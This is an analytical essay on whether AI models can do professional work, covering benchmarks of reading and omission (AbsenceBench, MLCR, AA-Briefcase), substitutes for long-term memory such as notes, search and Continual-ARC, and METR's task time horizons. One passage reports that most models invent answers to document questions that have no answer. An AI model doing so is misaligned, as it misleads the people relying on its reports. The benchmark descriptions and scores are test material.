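The extra records raised the scores on questions about conflicts and earlier versions by about 20 points, so many of the original failures came from the search. Even with 50 records, the model scored over 20 points lower on these questions than on stated facts. Part of that difference may also come from the search, since it has to find at least two records for a conflict. The study didn't test any models from the GPT-6 generation, which might do better.

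Noticing missing text is a different problem, because there is nothing on the page to find. For *AbsenceBench*, Fu, Shrivastava and colleagues (2025) removed about a tenth of the lines from poems, lists of numbers and code changes, then gave models both versions and asked which lines were gone. Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored 69.6 percent on a measure that penalises both missed lines and false alarms. When the researchers instead inserted foreign lines into poems, the model found nearly all of them.

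Fu and colleagues suspect that the cause is attention, the mechanism by which a model relates pieces of text to each other, because a gap contains no text to relate. Marking each gap with a placeholder improved scores by 35.7 percent on average. These are old models, and ordinary software can compare two versions of a file perfectly. At work, however, there is usually no complete version to compare with. *Judging Is Not Enumerating* (2026) tests this harder case by having models review lists of acceptable answers that may be incomplete. The newer GPT-5.1 suggested additions, but it detected real omissions no more often than it raised false alarms.

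In an example from professional work, Wisedocs, a company that works on insurance and medical claims, wrote test questions about ten invented patients, each with 50 to 150 medical summaries. Wisedocs' *MLCR v1.1* counts an answer as accurate if nothing in it is wrong, and complete if it covers the reasoning and evidence in a reference answer. The absence of a record also counts as evidence, so if no doctor recorded that a patient refused surgery, a complete answer to a question about a refusal has to mention that.

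Artificial Analysis' *MLCR-AA* gives results for the 60 hardest questions as of late November 2026. The highest accuracy score was 98.9 percent, and the highest completeness score was 64.8 percent. No model gave answers that were both accurate and complete more than 43.9 percent of the time. Other language models grade the answers and sometimes disagree about what counts as enough evidence, so the exact numbers are uncertain. But the 34-point gap between the best accuracy and the best completeness is too large to dismiss.

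Clinicians have confirmed similar omissions in AI summaries of hospital stays. In *OmitEHR* (2026), software searched the summaries of 25 admissions for important omissions, and in 24 of them it found at least one that two clinicians both confirmed. The clinicians saw AI-written explanations of each suspected omission, which may have influenced them. The result suggests that a second program can catch some of what the first leaves out. Epoch AI noticed that models had a related weakness on its own research tasks, where they struggled to pick out the key findings.

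### AA-Briefcase

AA-Briefcase tests both reading large collections of files and writing finished documents. Artificial Analysis' *Announcing AA-Briefcase* (2026) describes four simulated projects, each several weeks long, with 91 tasks in total. Professionals from companies such as Google and McKinsey spent months writing them. The nearly 2,000 source files include more than 3,500 emails and 25,000 Slack messages, some of which contradict each other. The model has to produce documents such as financial models and board presentations.

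Graders check each submission against a list of pass-or-fail criteria and compare the quality of its analysis and presentation with that of another model's submission. Some criteria concern the reader's convenience. For example, one public sample task in Artificial Analysis' *AA Briefcase Lite* is to write a one-page market overview. A submission fails one criterion if it runs to a second page or if its single page is larger than A3.

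In June 2026 the leading model, Claude Fable 5, met all the criteria on only 3 percent of tasks. On 31 of the 91 tasks, no model met more than half the criteria. Artificial Analysis worked out how many files a model had to read to pass each check. The stronger models passed only about 55 percent of the checks that required nothing beyond the instructions and about 40 percent of those that required five or more files, so searching through many files explains a fairly small part of the failures. Weaker models often missed relevant files or produced nothing usable, while stronger models more often left some requirements unmet.

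Newer models have since taken the lead. Artificial Analysis' *AA-Briefcase v1.1* ranked Claude Sonnet 5.5 first in early December, but its Elo ratings only compare models with each other. They do not measure how much of the work is now good enough to use. The benchmark also tests less long-term memory than readers might expect from its multi-week projects, because the model starts every task without its own earlier submissions.

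### Prose that readers prefer

Blind comparisons make AI writing look much better than these benchmarks do. *Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books* (2025) reports 10,920 judgments of paired excerpts, one by an expert writer and one by AI. When the AI had only a prompt with instructions and examples, 28 readers with graduate training in creative writing preferred the human text by about eight to one for quality. The 516 general readers preferred the AI text.

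The general readers hardly agreed with one another, though. Their agreement was 0.08, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, compared with 0.41 for the trained readers. The trained readers' verdict is therefore better evidence of quality, but it did not hold for all AI text. The University of Michigan's *When AI learns an author's voice, even experts prefer it* (2026) reports that even the experts often preferred the AI's writing after it had trained on an author's books.

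Blinding matters in such tests. In *Everyone prefers human writers, including AI*, Haverals and Martin (2025) had people and models judge literary passages with and without author labels, and found a bias in favour of human authors.

Blind tests show that AI can produce prose that people like, but the judges never see the material the writer worked from. A graceful letter to Henley that left out the promised refund would beat a clumsy one that included it. The tests also use short passages. SmarterX cites the writer Ben Mauk, who objected to a popular quiz of this kind because voice and argument develop over thousands of words.

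A professional must also know what evidence supports a claim and admit when there isn't enough. Models' results on this are mixed. The best model's 98.9 percent accuracy on the medical records shows that it rarely contradicts its source. But some questions in GDP.pdf have no answer in the document, and Garre and colleagues found that most models invented one.

### Is literacy still the limit?

People already use AI for a lot of routine writing, which suggests that literacy no longer holds models back. Gallup found that frequent users of AI spend less time writing at work, and SmarterX reports that the news site Cleveland.com has announced it will use AI for writing. Max Read, in *What do "which is A.I.?" quizzes tell us?*, calls one such quiz a "deeply defective experiment" but thinks most people would have trouble recognising well-prompted AI writing.

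This argument is strong for emails, summaries and first drafts, because the person who asks for them usually supplies the facts, knows the recipient and reads the result before sending it. It is weaker for unsupervised work. To judge how much of the remaining trouble comes from poor literacy, one can give the model the relevant passage and ask about it directly. If the model answers correctly, it can read the passage, and its original failure had another cause.

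Some failures are visual. The literacy tasks in the battery use only text, but a professional document may contain maps, floor plans and tables with merged cells. In an insurance task Surge AI describes, models placed a house inside a storm's hail zone although the map showed it outside, then presented the mistake in a neat table. Reducto, which sells software that converts documents into structured text, says adding its output raised scores on GDP.pdf by 9 points. If so, poor vision explains only a minority of the failures.

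Other failures come from missing context, as when the search never returns the message that corrects a deadline.

Some do belong to literacy, though to a more specialised kind than the battery measures. Garre and colleagues found that models quoted superseded sections of property deeds as if they were still in force. With insurance policies, models read the coverage terms but stopped before the exclusions. The sentences are not especially difficult, but a professional reader knows that a later amendment or an exclusion can change what they mean.

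Most of the omissions look like failures of judgement. A model that almost never misstates a medical record can evidently read it, and would probably find the missing fact if asked. But the person who needs the summary often doesn't know to ask, because they don't know the fact exists. In a reading test closer to the job, the model would get the whole file without a question and have to decide what the client needs to know.

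## Long-term memory: whether notes and long contexts can replace it

A bookkeeper uses past experience with a client to judge what that client needs to know. A model can lack this kind of memory without losing points on most benchmarks, because their questions don't depend on earlier ones.

At work, forgetting takes up other people's time. Suppose the building firm has 20 habits and exceptions that nobody has written down. Ten of them come up on any given day, and the owner takes five minutes to explain each one. On the first day, a new bookkeeper and a model without memory each need 50 minutes of explanation. The bookkeeper soon knows all 20, so by the hundredth day the owner has spent a total of 100 minutes explaining them to her. The owner has spent 5,000 minutes, or about 83 hours, explaining them to the model. A benchmark resembles the first day, and usually leaves out even those 50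 minutes, because its makers have put the explanations into the questions.

### Four ways to make up for missing memory

A language model's knowledge is stored in its weights, the billions of numbers that training adjusts, and these normally stay fixed while people use the model. In *The bitter lesson for agent memory*, Kumar (2026) compares models to the hero of the film *Memento*, who cannot form new memories and relies on photographs, notes and tattoos. Developers have four main ways to make up for this limitation.

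The simplest substitute for long-term memory is a long context window. The scaffold keeps everything the model has read and written in one continuous text, and the model can draw on any part of it when it produces the next word. Nobody has to decide in advance what will matter. But windows are finite, and long ones require a lot of computation. In standard models, the computation needed to relate every piece of text to every other grows with the square of the length. For this reason, Patel doubted in 2025 that windows could grow from 2 million tokens to 1 billion without a new design, according to TBPN Digest's *Why continual learning—not raw intelligence—is the real bottleneck to AGI* (2025). A window 500 times as long would need about 250,000 times as much of this computation.

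When the context window fills up, the scaffold has to drop old text or replace it with a summary. The summary might record that the firm waived Henley's delivery charges but omit that the owner never confirmed this in writing.

The second method is search. The scaffold stores emails, documents and logs of earlier sessions outside the model. When a request comes in, the model or a separate program searches them and copies the best matches into the context window. The store can be any size, but a search finds only what resembles the query. If the owner asks for "the usual invoice for Henley", the search will find old invoices, but perhaps not the message that says "fine, forget the delivery" without naming anyone. Search also fails if nothing prompts the model to look.

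Models can also save notes to files and read them in later sessions. Notes are shorter than logs and can hold conclusions as well as facts. But the model has to decide what is worth remembering "before it knows what's next", as Anthropic's *The components of agent memory* (2026) puts it. A note can also be wrong or go out of date, and in the next session the model lacks the memory of writing it that might have made it doubt the note.

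Finally, developers can change the model's weights by training it on its own experience. The model then has nothing to look up, because the new knowledge affects how it responds to everything. This could capture skills that nobody can put into words. But the same weights hold everything else the model knows, so new training can damage old abilities, a problem called catastrophic forgetting. The reinforcement-learning pioneer Rich Sutton calls it "totally curable" in Sequoia Capital's *Why AI Models Stop Learning, and How to Start It Again*, though he has co-founded a company to build systems that keep learning. Mistakes are also harder to fix in weights than in external memory, where, as Lorica (2026) points out in *8 Ways to Make Agent Memory Earn Its Keep*, people can more easily inspect, correct and undo changes.

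### Whether a substitute is good enough

Hendrycks and colleagues gave GPT-5 a zero for memory storage in 2025, even though it had both a long context and search. They count both among the workarounds they call "capability contortions". A long context uses a very large working memory in place of long-term memory, which takes a lot of computation. Search retrieves facts from a database, but in their view it does not replace a lasting record of experience that the model keeps updating.

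Anthropic uses a different definition, according to *에이전트 메모리, 많이 저장하기보다 검증하고 다시 정리하기* (박정환, 2026), a detailed Korean account of the research. Under this definition, memory is knowledge that an agent gains from experience and stores in a readable form between sessions, which includes notes and searchable logs but not changes to the weights. A model with a folder of notes therefore has long-term memory, regardless of how it would score on a psychologist's memory test.

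People use external memory too. A doctor reads a patient's file before an appointment, and nobody thinks this hides a defect in the doctor. But the doctor also knows from experience which parts of a file to distrust, and has become better at medicine by treating other patients. Researchers can test whether a model can get the same benefits from its files.

### Tests of recall

Many memory benchmarks give a model access to a long record of chats with a user and test whether it can answer questions about them, such as which supplier the user found too slow. Kumar reports that an agent that simply searches its own raw logs scores highest on all the major memory benchmarks, ahead of specialised memory systems. It also gets better as the underlying model improves. Kumar writes for Hatchery, which makes software for agents and so has a commercial interest in the subject.

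This is good evidence that a substitute is enough, at least for remembering what someone said. It also shows a limit of the tests, because searching a transcript can only be the best strategy if the questions give the model a fair idea of what to search for. "Which supplier did I find too slow?" does this, but a request like "Can you sort out the Henley invoice?" gives no hint that the model should look for a phone call in March. Such benchmarks also stop once the model has retrieved the fact, so they do not measure whether remembering it improves the model's work.

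### Comparing an agent with a version that forgets

Lorica notes that an agent can solve 95 percent of its tasks without getting any better at them. Improvement over time is not a reliable sign of learning either, because later tasks may be easier or harder than early ones. The most informative control is an identical agent that does the same tasks in the same order, but with its memory wiped before each one. If the two perform equally well, the first agent's memory isn't helping, however much it contains.

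In *Continual-ARC*, Lenton, Arif and Mahmood (2026) built a benchmark around this control. They work at Unify, which builds agent systems. Their main experiments use puzzles from ARC-AGI-1, the first edition of the ARC benchmark. In each puzzle, a hidden rule turns one coloured grid into another, for instance by drawing diagonal lines from every coloured cell. Software generates fresh puzzles for each rule, so an agent that remembers the rule can solve a new puzzle immediately, while remembering an old answer doesn't help.

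The agent works through 200 puzzles based on 25 rules. Each rule comes up eight times, in bursts, with a gap of as many as 141 puzzles before it returns. A label tells the agent which rule applies, but not what the rule is. The agent can ask for a worked example or submit an answer, and it hears only whether the answer was right. Each example and each wrong answer costs one point, up to eight of each, and an unsolved puzzle costs the full 16. If U is the average share of this budget that the agent uses, and U₀ is the share that the wiped version uses, the benefit of memory is

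S = (U₀ − U) / U₀

If the wiped version needs 20 percent of the budget and the agent needs 15 percent, S is 0.25. S is 0 if the agent's memory doesn't help and negative if it misleads the agent.

After the 200 puzzles, the researchers freeze the agent's memory and give it two tests of 100 puzzles each. One contains new puzzles based on the 25 familiar rules. The other uses 100 rules the agent hasn't seen, to test whether experience has made it better at such puzzles in general.

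The experiment confirms that comparing early results with later ones would be misleading. Models that could not keep anything between puzzles used 3 to 16 percentage points more of the budget when a rule returned than when it first appeared. Comparing an agent with its wiped version can also mislead, because the agent can seem to learn a lot if the wiped version does unusually badly. With an empty memory, the small model Qwen3.5-9B solved 18 of the 100 unfamiliar puzzles inside an agent scaffold, but 31 in a simple loop without one. Lenton and colleagues therefore also publish the absolute results.

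### Choosing what to write down

Anthropic had Claude models play the video game *Pokémon Red* with a folder for notes. 机器之心's *会做梦的AI，记性反而更好？* (2026), a Chinese report on the research, describes two models' notes after about 10,000 steps. Claude Sonnet 3.7 had created 413 files in 225 folders, with a separate file for each battle, item and character it met. It had won one badge, the game's marker of progress. Claude Fable 5 had ten files and four badges.

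The older model's notes went out of date as fast as the game changed, and it spent more and more of its time on them. Near the end it began a fourth "main" folder, and over the next 17 steps it created six files and deleted nine without making a move in the game. Fable 5 wrote down plans, routes and rules that it had tested. For example, after seven failed attempts to catch one of the easiest creatures in the game, it noted that changing the timing of its key presses had worked. It left out anything it could see on the screen, such as its position and money.

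The comparison shows how differently the two models take notes, but it doesn't measure how much the notes helped. Fable 5 is much newer and might have won more badges even without notes.

A second experiment did test models without memory. Claude answered a series of questions by querying a database, and after each answer it was told the correct one and could write a note. Every question began in a new session, so only the notes carried over. 박정환 reports that Claude Opus 5.5 scored an average of 0.838 with notes and 0.655 without, and that Claude Sonnet 5.5 scored 0.833 and 0.644. The models that took better notes recorded a rule along with the evidence for it. Claude Sonnet 4.6 mostly recorded scattered, untested guesses, and it read its notes before fewer than half of the questions.

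Instructions on how to use notes made a large difference. When Anthropic told Sonnet 4.6 to read its notes first and test its guesses, its score rose from 0.364 to 0.641. Newer models needed less help, but bad instructions could hurt them. Claude Opus 4.7 and Claude Opus 5 lost most of the benefit of memory when Anthropic told them to record only their failures.

The results from Continual-ARC are less encouraging. Lenton and colleagues ran OpenAI's GPT-6 Luna in three publicly available scaffolds, and memory produced no measurable savings in any of them. The model's instructions stated that the rules would come back. Yet in 600 sessions with one scaffold, prime-agent, it stored nothing that outlasted a session. That scaffold discards notes by default when a session ends, and some of its add-on tools had failed to load, so the model was not the only cause.

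When GPT-6 Luna was prompted after every puzzle to save whatever might help, S rose to 0.42 in prime-agent, with no clear gain in the other two scaffolds. Detailed instructions to write a small program for each rule, test it and reuse it raised S to between 0.62 and 0.72 in all three. The model could evidently do everything required once it was told how. Few new employees need a reminder after every task that it may come up again, although they also have to learn a firm's filing system.

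### Finding the note again

GLM-5.3 Flash, another model that Lenton and colleagues tested, did save useful notes in prime-agent, writing 106 that covered all 25 rules. But the scaffold displayed at most six notes at the start of each puzzle, and it selected them before it had any information about the puzzle. On 154 occasions, the model returned to a rule it already had a note for, and the scaffold displayed that note on only 40 of them.

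| | Examples requested per puzzle | Budget used (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Note displayed (40 returns) | 0.88 | 10.6 |
| Note saved but not displayed (114 returns) | 2.11 | 23.7 |
| Wiped memory | 2.29 | 24.7 |

Notes that the scaffold did not display gave the model almost no benefit. The 40 cases were not a random sample, so the benefit of seeing a note may be somewhat larger or smaller. The model could have searched for the missing notes, but it consulted its store only 43 of the 154 times a puzzle returned. The same problem appeared in another scaffold, openclaw. When the researchers asked GPT-6 Luna to save more there, it wrote dozens of notes, many named after a particular puzzle, but almost never opened the right one when that puzzle returned.

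To handle large stores of information, Anthropic has Claude organise them between sessions, a process it calls "dreaming". Claude rereads its logs and notes, corrects them and builds a wiki of linked pages on particular subjects. Anthropic tried this on about 350,000 internal files, some 420 million tokens, from Stainless, a software company it had bought. On 25 questions about the files, answers based on the wiki alone met 13 percent of the grading criteria after two sessions of dreaming and 48 percent after 128. Answers based on search alone met 53 percent, and those based on both search and the wiki met 61 percent.

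The gain from 53 to 61 percent could be partly luck, because the test had only 25 questions. The wiki helped more on 24 questions about company mergers, raising the score from 73 percent with search alone to 87 percent. Most of those questions required facts from several files. When one file contained the whole answer, the wiki made no clear difference. In one case, Claude's wiki was longer than the ten documents it was made from.

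Kumar found that dreaming added nothing to plain search of the logs when the model was strong. This seems to contradict Anthropic's finding, but a question about something a user once said can often be answered from one or two places in the logs, and Anthropic also found little benefit for such questions. An employee who has been with a firm for years is most useful for questions whose answers are more scattered. For example, the reasons the firm stopped working with a certain supplier may be spread across a dozen messages, none of which would look important on its own.

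### Notes that are wrong or out of date

At one point in *Pokémon Red*, the player has to get through a mountain from west to east. Claude wrote that a building was on the east side, but it was on the west. On leaving the building, Claude concluded that it had already gotten through the mountain and noted that this part of the game was done. A few steps later, it dropped down a one-way ledge onto the road it had come from. It did this three times, wrote that it would rather stop than keep going in circles, and never reached the next city.

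Anthropic then had Claude check the same notes against the record of the session. Claude corrected the mistake, and with the new notes it walked back through the mountain and reached the city. Only the notes differed, so the comparison isolates their effect, although it rests on a single pair of runs. A person who had walked through the mountain would have other memories of the trip to check the note against, but Claude had only the note until Anthropic made it reread the record.

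Notes that were once correct can do similar harm. Bronsdon (2026), in *The State of Agent Memory*, cites an experiment in which the facts changed partway through. After the change, an agent that only added to its memory scored 0.21, while an agent with no memory scored 0.31. *Tracing the Thoughts of a Coding Agent Playing ARC-AGI-3* (2026) examines 4,786 scripts that agents wrote for themselves over seven runs. When a new task began, the agents started a separate part of their memory instead of reconciling it with what they already had, and stale material made them worse at later tasks. In the bookkeeper's case, the model might still obey a note never to charge Henley for delivery two years after a new contract made the note out of date.

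Agents that share a memory can also overwrite one another's entries. This happened in one of Anthropic's experiments, where several agents filled in the same table of contract terms, and a legal briefing based on the result contained only 41 of the 57 facts it needed. Claude then studied the failures and revised its own instructions so that each contract got its own page. Lorica reports that the new version captured all 57 facts. But Anthropic scored the revised instructions on the same task Claude had used to revise them, so the result is little evidence of how well they would work on a new set of contracts.

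### Getting better at unfamiliar work

So far, memory has meant doing a familiar thing again more cheaply. People also expect an employee to get better at things that are new. Continual-ARC's second test measures this, and its results for Qwen3.5-9B compare most of the substitutes directly:

| What Qwen3.5-9B kept | S on familiar rules | S on unfamiliar rules |
|---|---|---|
| Its own notes | −0.01 | −0.01 |
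| Every example it had paid for | 0.37 | −0.01 |
| A tested program for each rule | 0.65 | 0.03 |
| Files from a stronger model, to look up | 0.34 | −0.05 |
| The same files, all in the context window | 0.64 | 0.02 |
| Changes to its weights | 0.57 | 0.29 |

For the last row, Qwen worked on the puzzles while GLM-5.3 Flash, the stronger model, supplied its own reply to each situation Qwen reached. Training then adjusted a small set of added weights to make Qwen's replies more like those. On unfamiliar rules, Qwen went from solving about 18 puzzles in 100 to about 50. Some of that gain came from learning to operate the scaffold. But written advice from the researchers raised the untrained model only to between 22 and 33, so training must also have taught it something about solving such puzzles.

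The fifth row is the closest test of whether a long context can replace memory. The researchers put all 71 of the stronger model's files, about 89,000 tokens, into every request. On familiar rules, this worked about as well as changing the weights and much better than having Qwen look things up. On unfamiliar rules, it gave no measurable benefit. Hendrycks and colleagues are therefore right that something is missing, though it need not matter when the same work recurs, as their critics argue.

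This result may not generalise far, because Qwen3.5-9B is a small model and these are the easiest of the ARC puzzles. The weight changes also depended on a better model to copy, and the researchers' attempts to train Qwen without one failed. An employer would want a system that learns the job when no better one is available. Stronger models may also get more out of notes, since GLM-5.3 Flash got a small but measurable benefit from its own notes on unfamiliar rules, with S at 0.08 over three runs.

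Anthropic's database experiment falls between the two tests. Every question was new, but all concerned the same database, and notes helped a great deal. Most of what a bookkeeper learns in the first hundred days is similarly about things that stay the same, such as the clients, the suppliers and the owner's habits, even though the invoices are always new. Good notes could help a model a lot in such a job. They would help less in an apprentice's job, where the employer accepts poor work at first because he expects the apprentice to become good at the trade.

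### Dwarkesh Patel's change of mind

Dwarkesh Patel, who interviews AI researchers on his podcast, is one of the best-known advocates of the view that memory is what models lack. He made the case in an essay for the Dwarkesh Podcast (2025), after spending more than 100 hours building small AI tools for his own production work. He wrote that it was hard to get normal, humanlike labour out of the models because they lacked some fundamental abilities. He rejected the idea that large companies were slow to use AI because their managers were "too stodgy".

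The most important of these was continual learning, the ability to keep improving on the job. A model's first attempt might be as good as a new employee's, but each session began from the same point, so feedback on one attempt did not build up into skill. Transformer's *Teaching AI to learn* reports that Patel called this a "huge huge problem" and did not expect a solution within the next few years, and that Sutskever agreed with him. In *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)*, Patel (2025) added that AI companies were paying for practice environments that taught models to use a web browser or build financial models in Excel. If the companies were close to a system that learned as people do, Patel argued, it could pick up such skills at work, and there would be little point in teaching them beforehand.

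Patel (2026) writes in *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* that earlier in the year he would have put superintelligence at least most of a decade away. By November 2026, he expected AI to match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years at most, and the best experts in every field by 2030.

Mathematics was a large part of the reason. In about three years, models had gone from unreliable addition to solving a Millennium Prize problem, one of a few famous problems with a million-dollar reward. They had done this without being able to ask deep new questions. Patel thinks AI research suits them even better, because a researcher can measure whether a change makes training more efficient, and it doesn't matter much whether anyone understands why. He also cites METR, which spent three months inside Anthropic and concluded that progress on well-defined tasks there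 was twice as fast as a year before, mostly because of AI.

In *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement*, Patel (2026) still says that the missing learning abilities make models less productive, and that anyone who looks at GPT-6 and expects it to automate all office work is "totally wrong". But he no longer infers that progress will be slow because models cannot learn on the job. If models that lack this ability can still do AI research, they may find the methods that supply it, along with much else. He imagines as much progress in one year as there was between GPT-3 and GPT-6.

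The revised forecast depends on AI research being as easy to measure as Patel believes. One objection was that defining a good measure is most of the work. Patel replied by suggesting several measures, including how fast a model masters a video game it has never seen, which he considers one of the main remaining differences between people and AI. GPT-6 Astra's result on ARC-AGI-3 suggests that this difference is shrinking, at least in small games. Patel gives his video editor's job as an example of one that GPT-6 can't do.

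## Sustained agency: pursuing a goal over days without being prompted

A model that remembered every past project still couldn't do the video editor's job if Patel had to tell it what to do next. Over several days, an editor decides what to cut from an episode, repairs the sound, asks about a passage the guest might regret, and delivers the result. Hendrycks and colleagues' battery barely tests this ability to work unprompted. The ability has several parts, and a model can be good at some and poor at others.

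### The parts of agency

Suppose the owner of the building firm asks the bookkeeper on Monday to have the quarterly tax return ready by Friday.

| Part of agency | What the bookkeeper does | What an exam question supplies |
|---|---|---|
| Holding a goal | Is still working toward a correct return on Thursday, after many interruptions | The goal, in writing |
| Choosing the next step | Chases missing receipts before adding anything up | A task that someone has already narrowed down, with the facts it needs |
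| Noticing and repairing errors | Sees that the March total looks too high and finds a duplicate invoice | Nothing, but errors end with the answer |
| Checking finished work | Compares the return with the bank statements | Nothing, but an examiner checks it too |
| Knowing when to stop or ask | Asks the owner about Henley, but not about postage | A clear end, and nobody to ask |
| Staying within one's authority | Prepares the return but does not file it | A setting with nothing to damage |

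ARC-AGI-3 requires the player to work out the goal, but the game still shows when a level is over, and no key press can do any harm.

OpenAI describes progress on several of these parts in GPT-6 Astra. Earlier models sometimes mistook a message sent during a task for a new goal and lost track of the original request. Astra adds the new requirement to the old ones. When instructions are unclear, it fills routine gaps itself and asks a question if the answer could change the outcome. In OpenAI's coding tool Codex, it can continue with other work while it waits for a reply. If nobody replies, it makes sensible assumptions where it can, but holds back on decisions with serious consequences.

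A good bookkeeper would do the same. But OpenAI only gives examples of this behaviour and doesn't say how often Astra asks when it should or asks needlessly. An employer would want to know both, because needless questions reduce the time saved and failing to ask when necessary is dangerous.

### The arithmetic of long tasks

Small differences in reliability become large over many steps. If a model gets each step right with probability p, and one mistake ruins the task, its chance of completing n steps is

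pⁿ

A model that gets each step right 99 percent of the time completes a 100-step task 37 percent of the time (0.99¹⁰⁰). A model that gets each step right 99.9 percent of the time completes it 90 percent of the time. On a benchmark made of single steps, the two models would score 99 and 99.9, and few people would care about the difference.

A model can get the same improvement by catching and repairing its mistakes. If a model with reliability p repairs a share r of its mistakes, the rate of mistakes that remain is (1 − p)(1 − r). For a model that is 99 percent reliable and repairs nine mistakes in ten, that rate is 0.01 × 0.1 = 0.001, the same as for a 99.9 percent reliable model that repairs none.

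| Surviving mistakes per step | Success over 100 steps | Success over 1,000 steps | Steps at even odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 37% | 0.004% | 69 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 90% | 37% | 693 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 99% | 90% | 6,931 |

People manage long projects mainly by repairing mistakes. A bookkeeper often mistypes figures, but when the totals don't match the bank statement, she looks for the cause. Noticing errors therefore matters much more in a job than in an exam, where a candidate loses a mark for a mistake even if they would have found it the next morning.

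The formula assumes that every step carries the same independent risk of failure, but real mistakes tend to cluster. Suppose half of all tasks are easy enough that the model never fails, while it gets each step of the other half wrong 2 percent of the time. Average reliability is still 99 percent per step, but the model now completes 57 percent of 100-step tasks instead of 37 percent.

Clustering also makes self-checking less effective, because a model that misunderstood something will probably misunderstand it again when it checks. Suppose a fifth of its mistakes are misunderstandings that it never catches, and it catches nine in ten of the rest. The rate of uncaught mistakes is then 0.28 percent per step instead of 0.1, and success over 100 steps falls from 90 to 76 percent. A second person helps because they have different blind spots.

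Two further assumptions bias the formula in opposite directions. Many mistakes, such as filing a receipt in the wrong folder, do no lasting harm, so the formula underestimates the chance of success. But an early mistake can cause later ones, and a check only helps if it catches the error before the payment leaves the account.

### METR's time horizons

METR measures how long a task a model can complete, with length defined by the time a skilled person needs. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains the method. METR pays professionals with about five years' experience to attempt tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and for most tasks takes the geometric mean of the successful times. Each model then attempts every task six times. METR fits an S-shaped curve, called a logistic curve, to the results. It can be written as

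P(success) = 1 / [1 + (t/h)^b]

Here t is the human time, and b determines how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, the formula gives 0.5, so h is the model's 50 percent time horizon. The 80 percent horizon is the value of t at which the formula gives 0.8.

The choice of threshold matters a lot to an employer. A hypothetical model with a 50 percent horizon of 40 hours and b = 1 would have an 80 percent horizon of 10 hours, and it would be 99 percent reliable only on tasks of up to about 24 minutes. METR doesn't publish 99 percent horizons because measuring them would take many more tasks, most of them very short.

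METR's estimates of the 50 percent horizon rose from two seconds for GPT-2, released in 2019, to around 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026. But the test has few long tasks. Of its 228 tasks, METR (2026) counted 31 that take people eight hours or more. According to Metavert's *METR Benchmarking*, only five take 16 hours or more, and since May METR has warned that any estimate above 16 hours is unreliable.

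Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, updated the measurements for METR in November, using much longer tasks and some open-ended ones. Faisal (2026), in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*, reports that recent models, including GPT-6 Astra, can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the length of task they can finish doubles roughly every 3.6 months. If that continued, that length would reach a working year in about 20 months.

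The trend in time horizons is more certain than any single horizon. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reanalysed METR's data to allow for uncertainty in the human completion times. The doubling time always changed by less than 10 percent, but a systematic error in the human times, as large as the usual difference between two people, would multiply or divide the horizons by 2.3. Some doublings are also harder than others. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) found that 2-minute and 30-minute tasks are almost equally difficult for models, so extending the horizon from 3 minutes to 30 was much easier than extending it from 30 minutes to 5 hours.

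### What a week-long horizon means at work

A horizon of a week does not mean that a model can do a week of someone's job, for several reasons that METR gives. The people METR times are new to each task, as a new employee or a freelancer would be, and someone who knew the project would often be faster. The tasks are self-contained, with clear criteria that a computer can check. Models do worse on messier tasks, and their results drop substantially when people judge the whole piece of work. METR also expects horizons to differ between kinds of work by several orders of magnitude.

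However, many long jobs are made of short tasks. METR wouldn't count a thousand one-hour mathematics problems as a thousand-hour task, because a thousand people could each solve one. Its long tasks are typically more like repairing a complicated system in which each repair exposes a new fault. Much of a bookkeeper's work in a quarter is separate invoices, so it needs less sustained agency than you'd expect from its length. The hard part is dealing with whatever connects the invoices, such as a disputed charge that affects three of them.

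METR's results for GPT-5 also show that its failures were strongly concentrated on particular tasks. Its 50 percent horizon was about 2 hours and 17 minutes. In six attempts at each task of 90 minutes to 3 hours, it succeeded every time on about a third of the tasks, failed every time on another third and had mixed results on the rest. If each attempt had been a coin toss, it would have passed all six on only about 1 task in 64 and failed all six on about as many.

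An employer who learned which tasks GPT-5 always passed could give it those tasks with little risk. But running it again would not help with the tasks it always failed, and nobody knows in advance which group an unfamiliar task belongs to.

The best evidence on real assignments comes from AI companies. In September 2026, OpenAI announced in *Research acceleration* (2026) that it had reached its goal of building an automated "research intern", a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. People still set the priorities and judge which results to pursue.

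*AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) describes a second OpenAI report, from November, in which the company's agents completed 46 percent of the two-to-four-hour research tasks that staff delegated to them, without human help. The agents succeeded at 79 percent of checks on training runs but failed at 75 percent of complex programming tasks for the software that runs finished models. The research tasks, of which they completed nearly half, were between a twentieth and a tenth as long as METR's working week. This comparison is rough because the models and the standards of success may differ.

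Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, finds a much larger difference at 80 percent success. Naam used Epoch AI's general index to estimate that METR's method would have given 26.7 hours for the best models of September 2026. That is 133 times OpenAI's internal figure of about 12 minutes and 177 times Google's. When Naam compared the same models on both measures, the ratios were 33 for OpenAI and 41 for Google.

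Naam considers the objection that some of the delegated tasks may have been impossible. This could matter a lot at the 80 percent threshold, because if one task in five were impossible, a flawless agent would succeed 80 percent of the time and any real agent would have a very short 80 percent horizon. The 46 percent figure is less sensitive to this, but it lacks a human comparison, since nobody has reported how often a new researcher at OpenAI would have completed the same assignments. Still, the difference is too large for a few impossible tasks to explain fully. Work that people delegate seems to be considerably harder for agents than test tasks of the same length.

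### MirrorCode and Vending-Bench

Two benchmarks help to show which part of long work is difficult for AI models. MirrorCode, which Epoch AI developed with METR, requires a model to rebuild an entire program without seeing its source code. The model gets the program's documentation and some test inputs, and it can run the original any number of times to see the output. The 25 programs range from small Unix tools to interpreters for programming languages. The rebuilt version has to produce exactly the same output as the original on hundreds or thousands of tests. About a third of these tests are hidden from the model, so it can't pass by storing the answers in a table.

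On the public leaderboard, each attempt can last up to seven days and use up to 10 billion tokens. A simple scaffold lets the model run commands, edit files and check its progress against the visible tests. The scaffold also condenses old text whenever the context window fills up.

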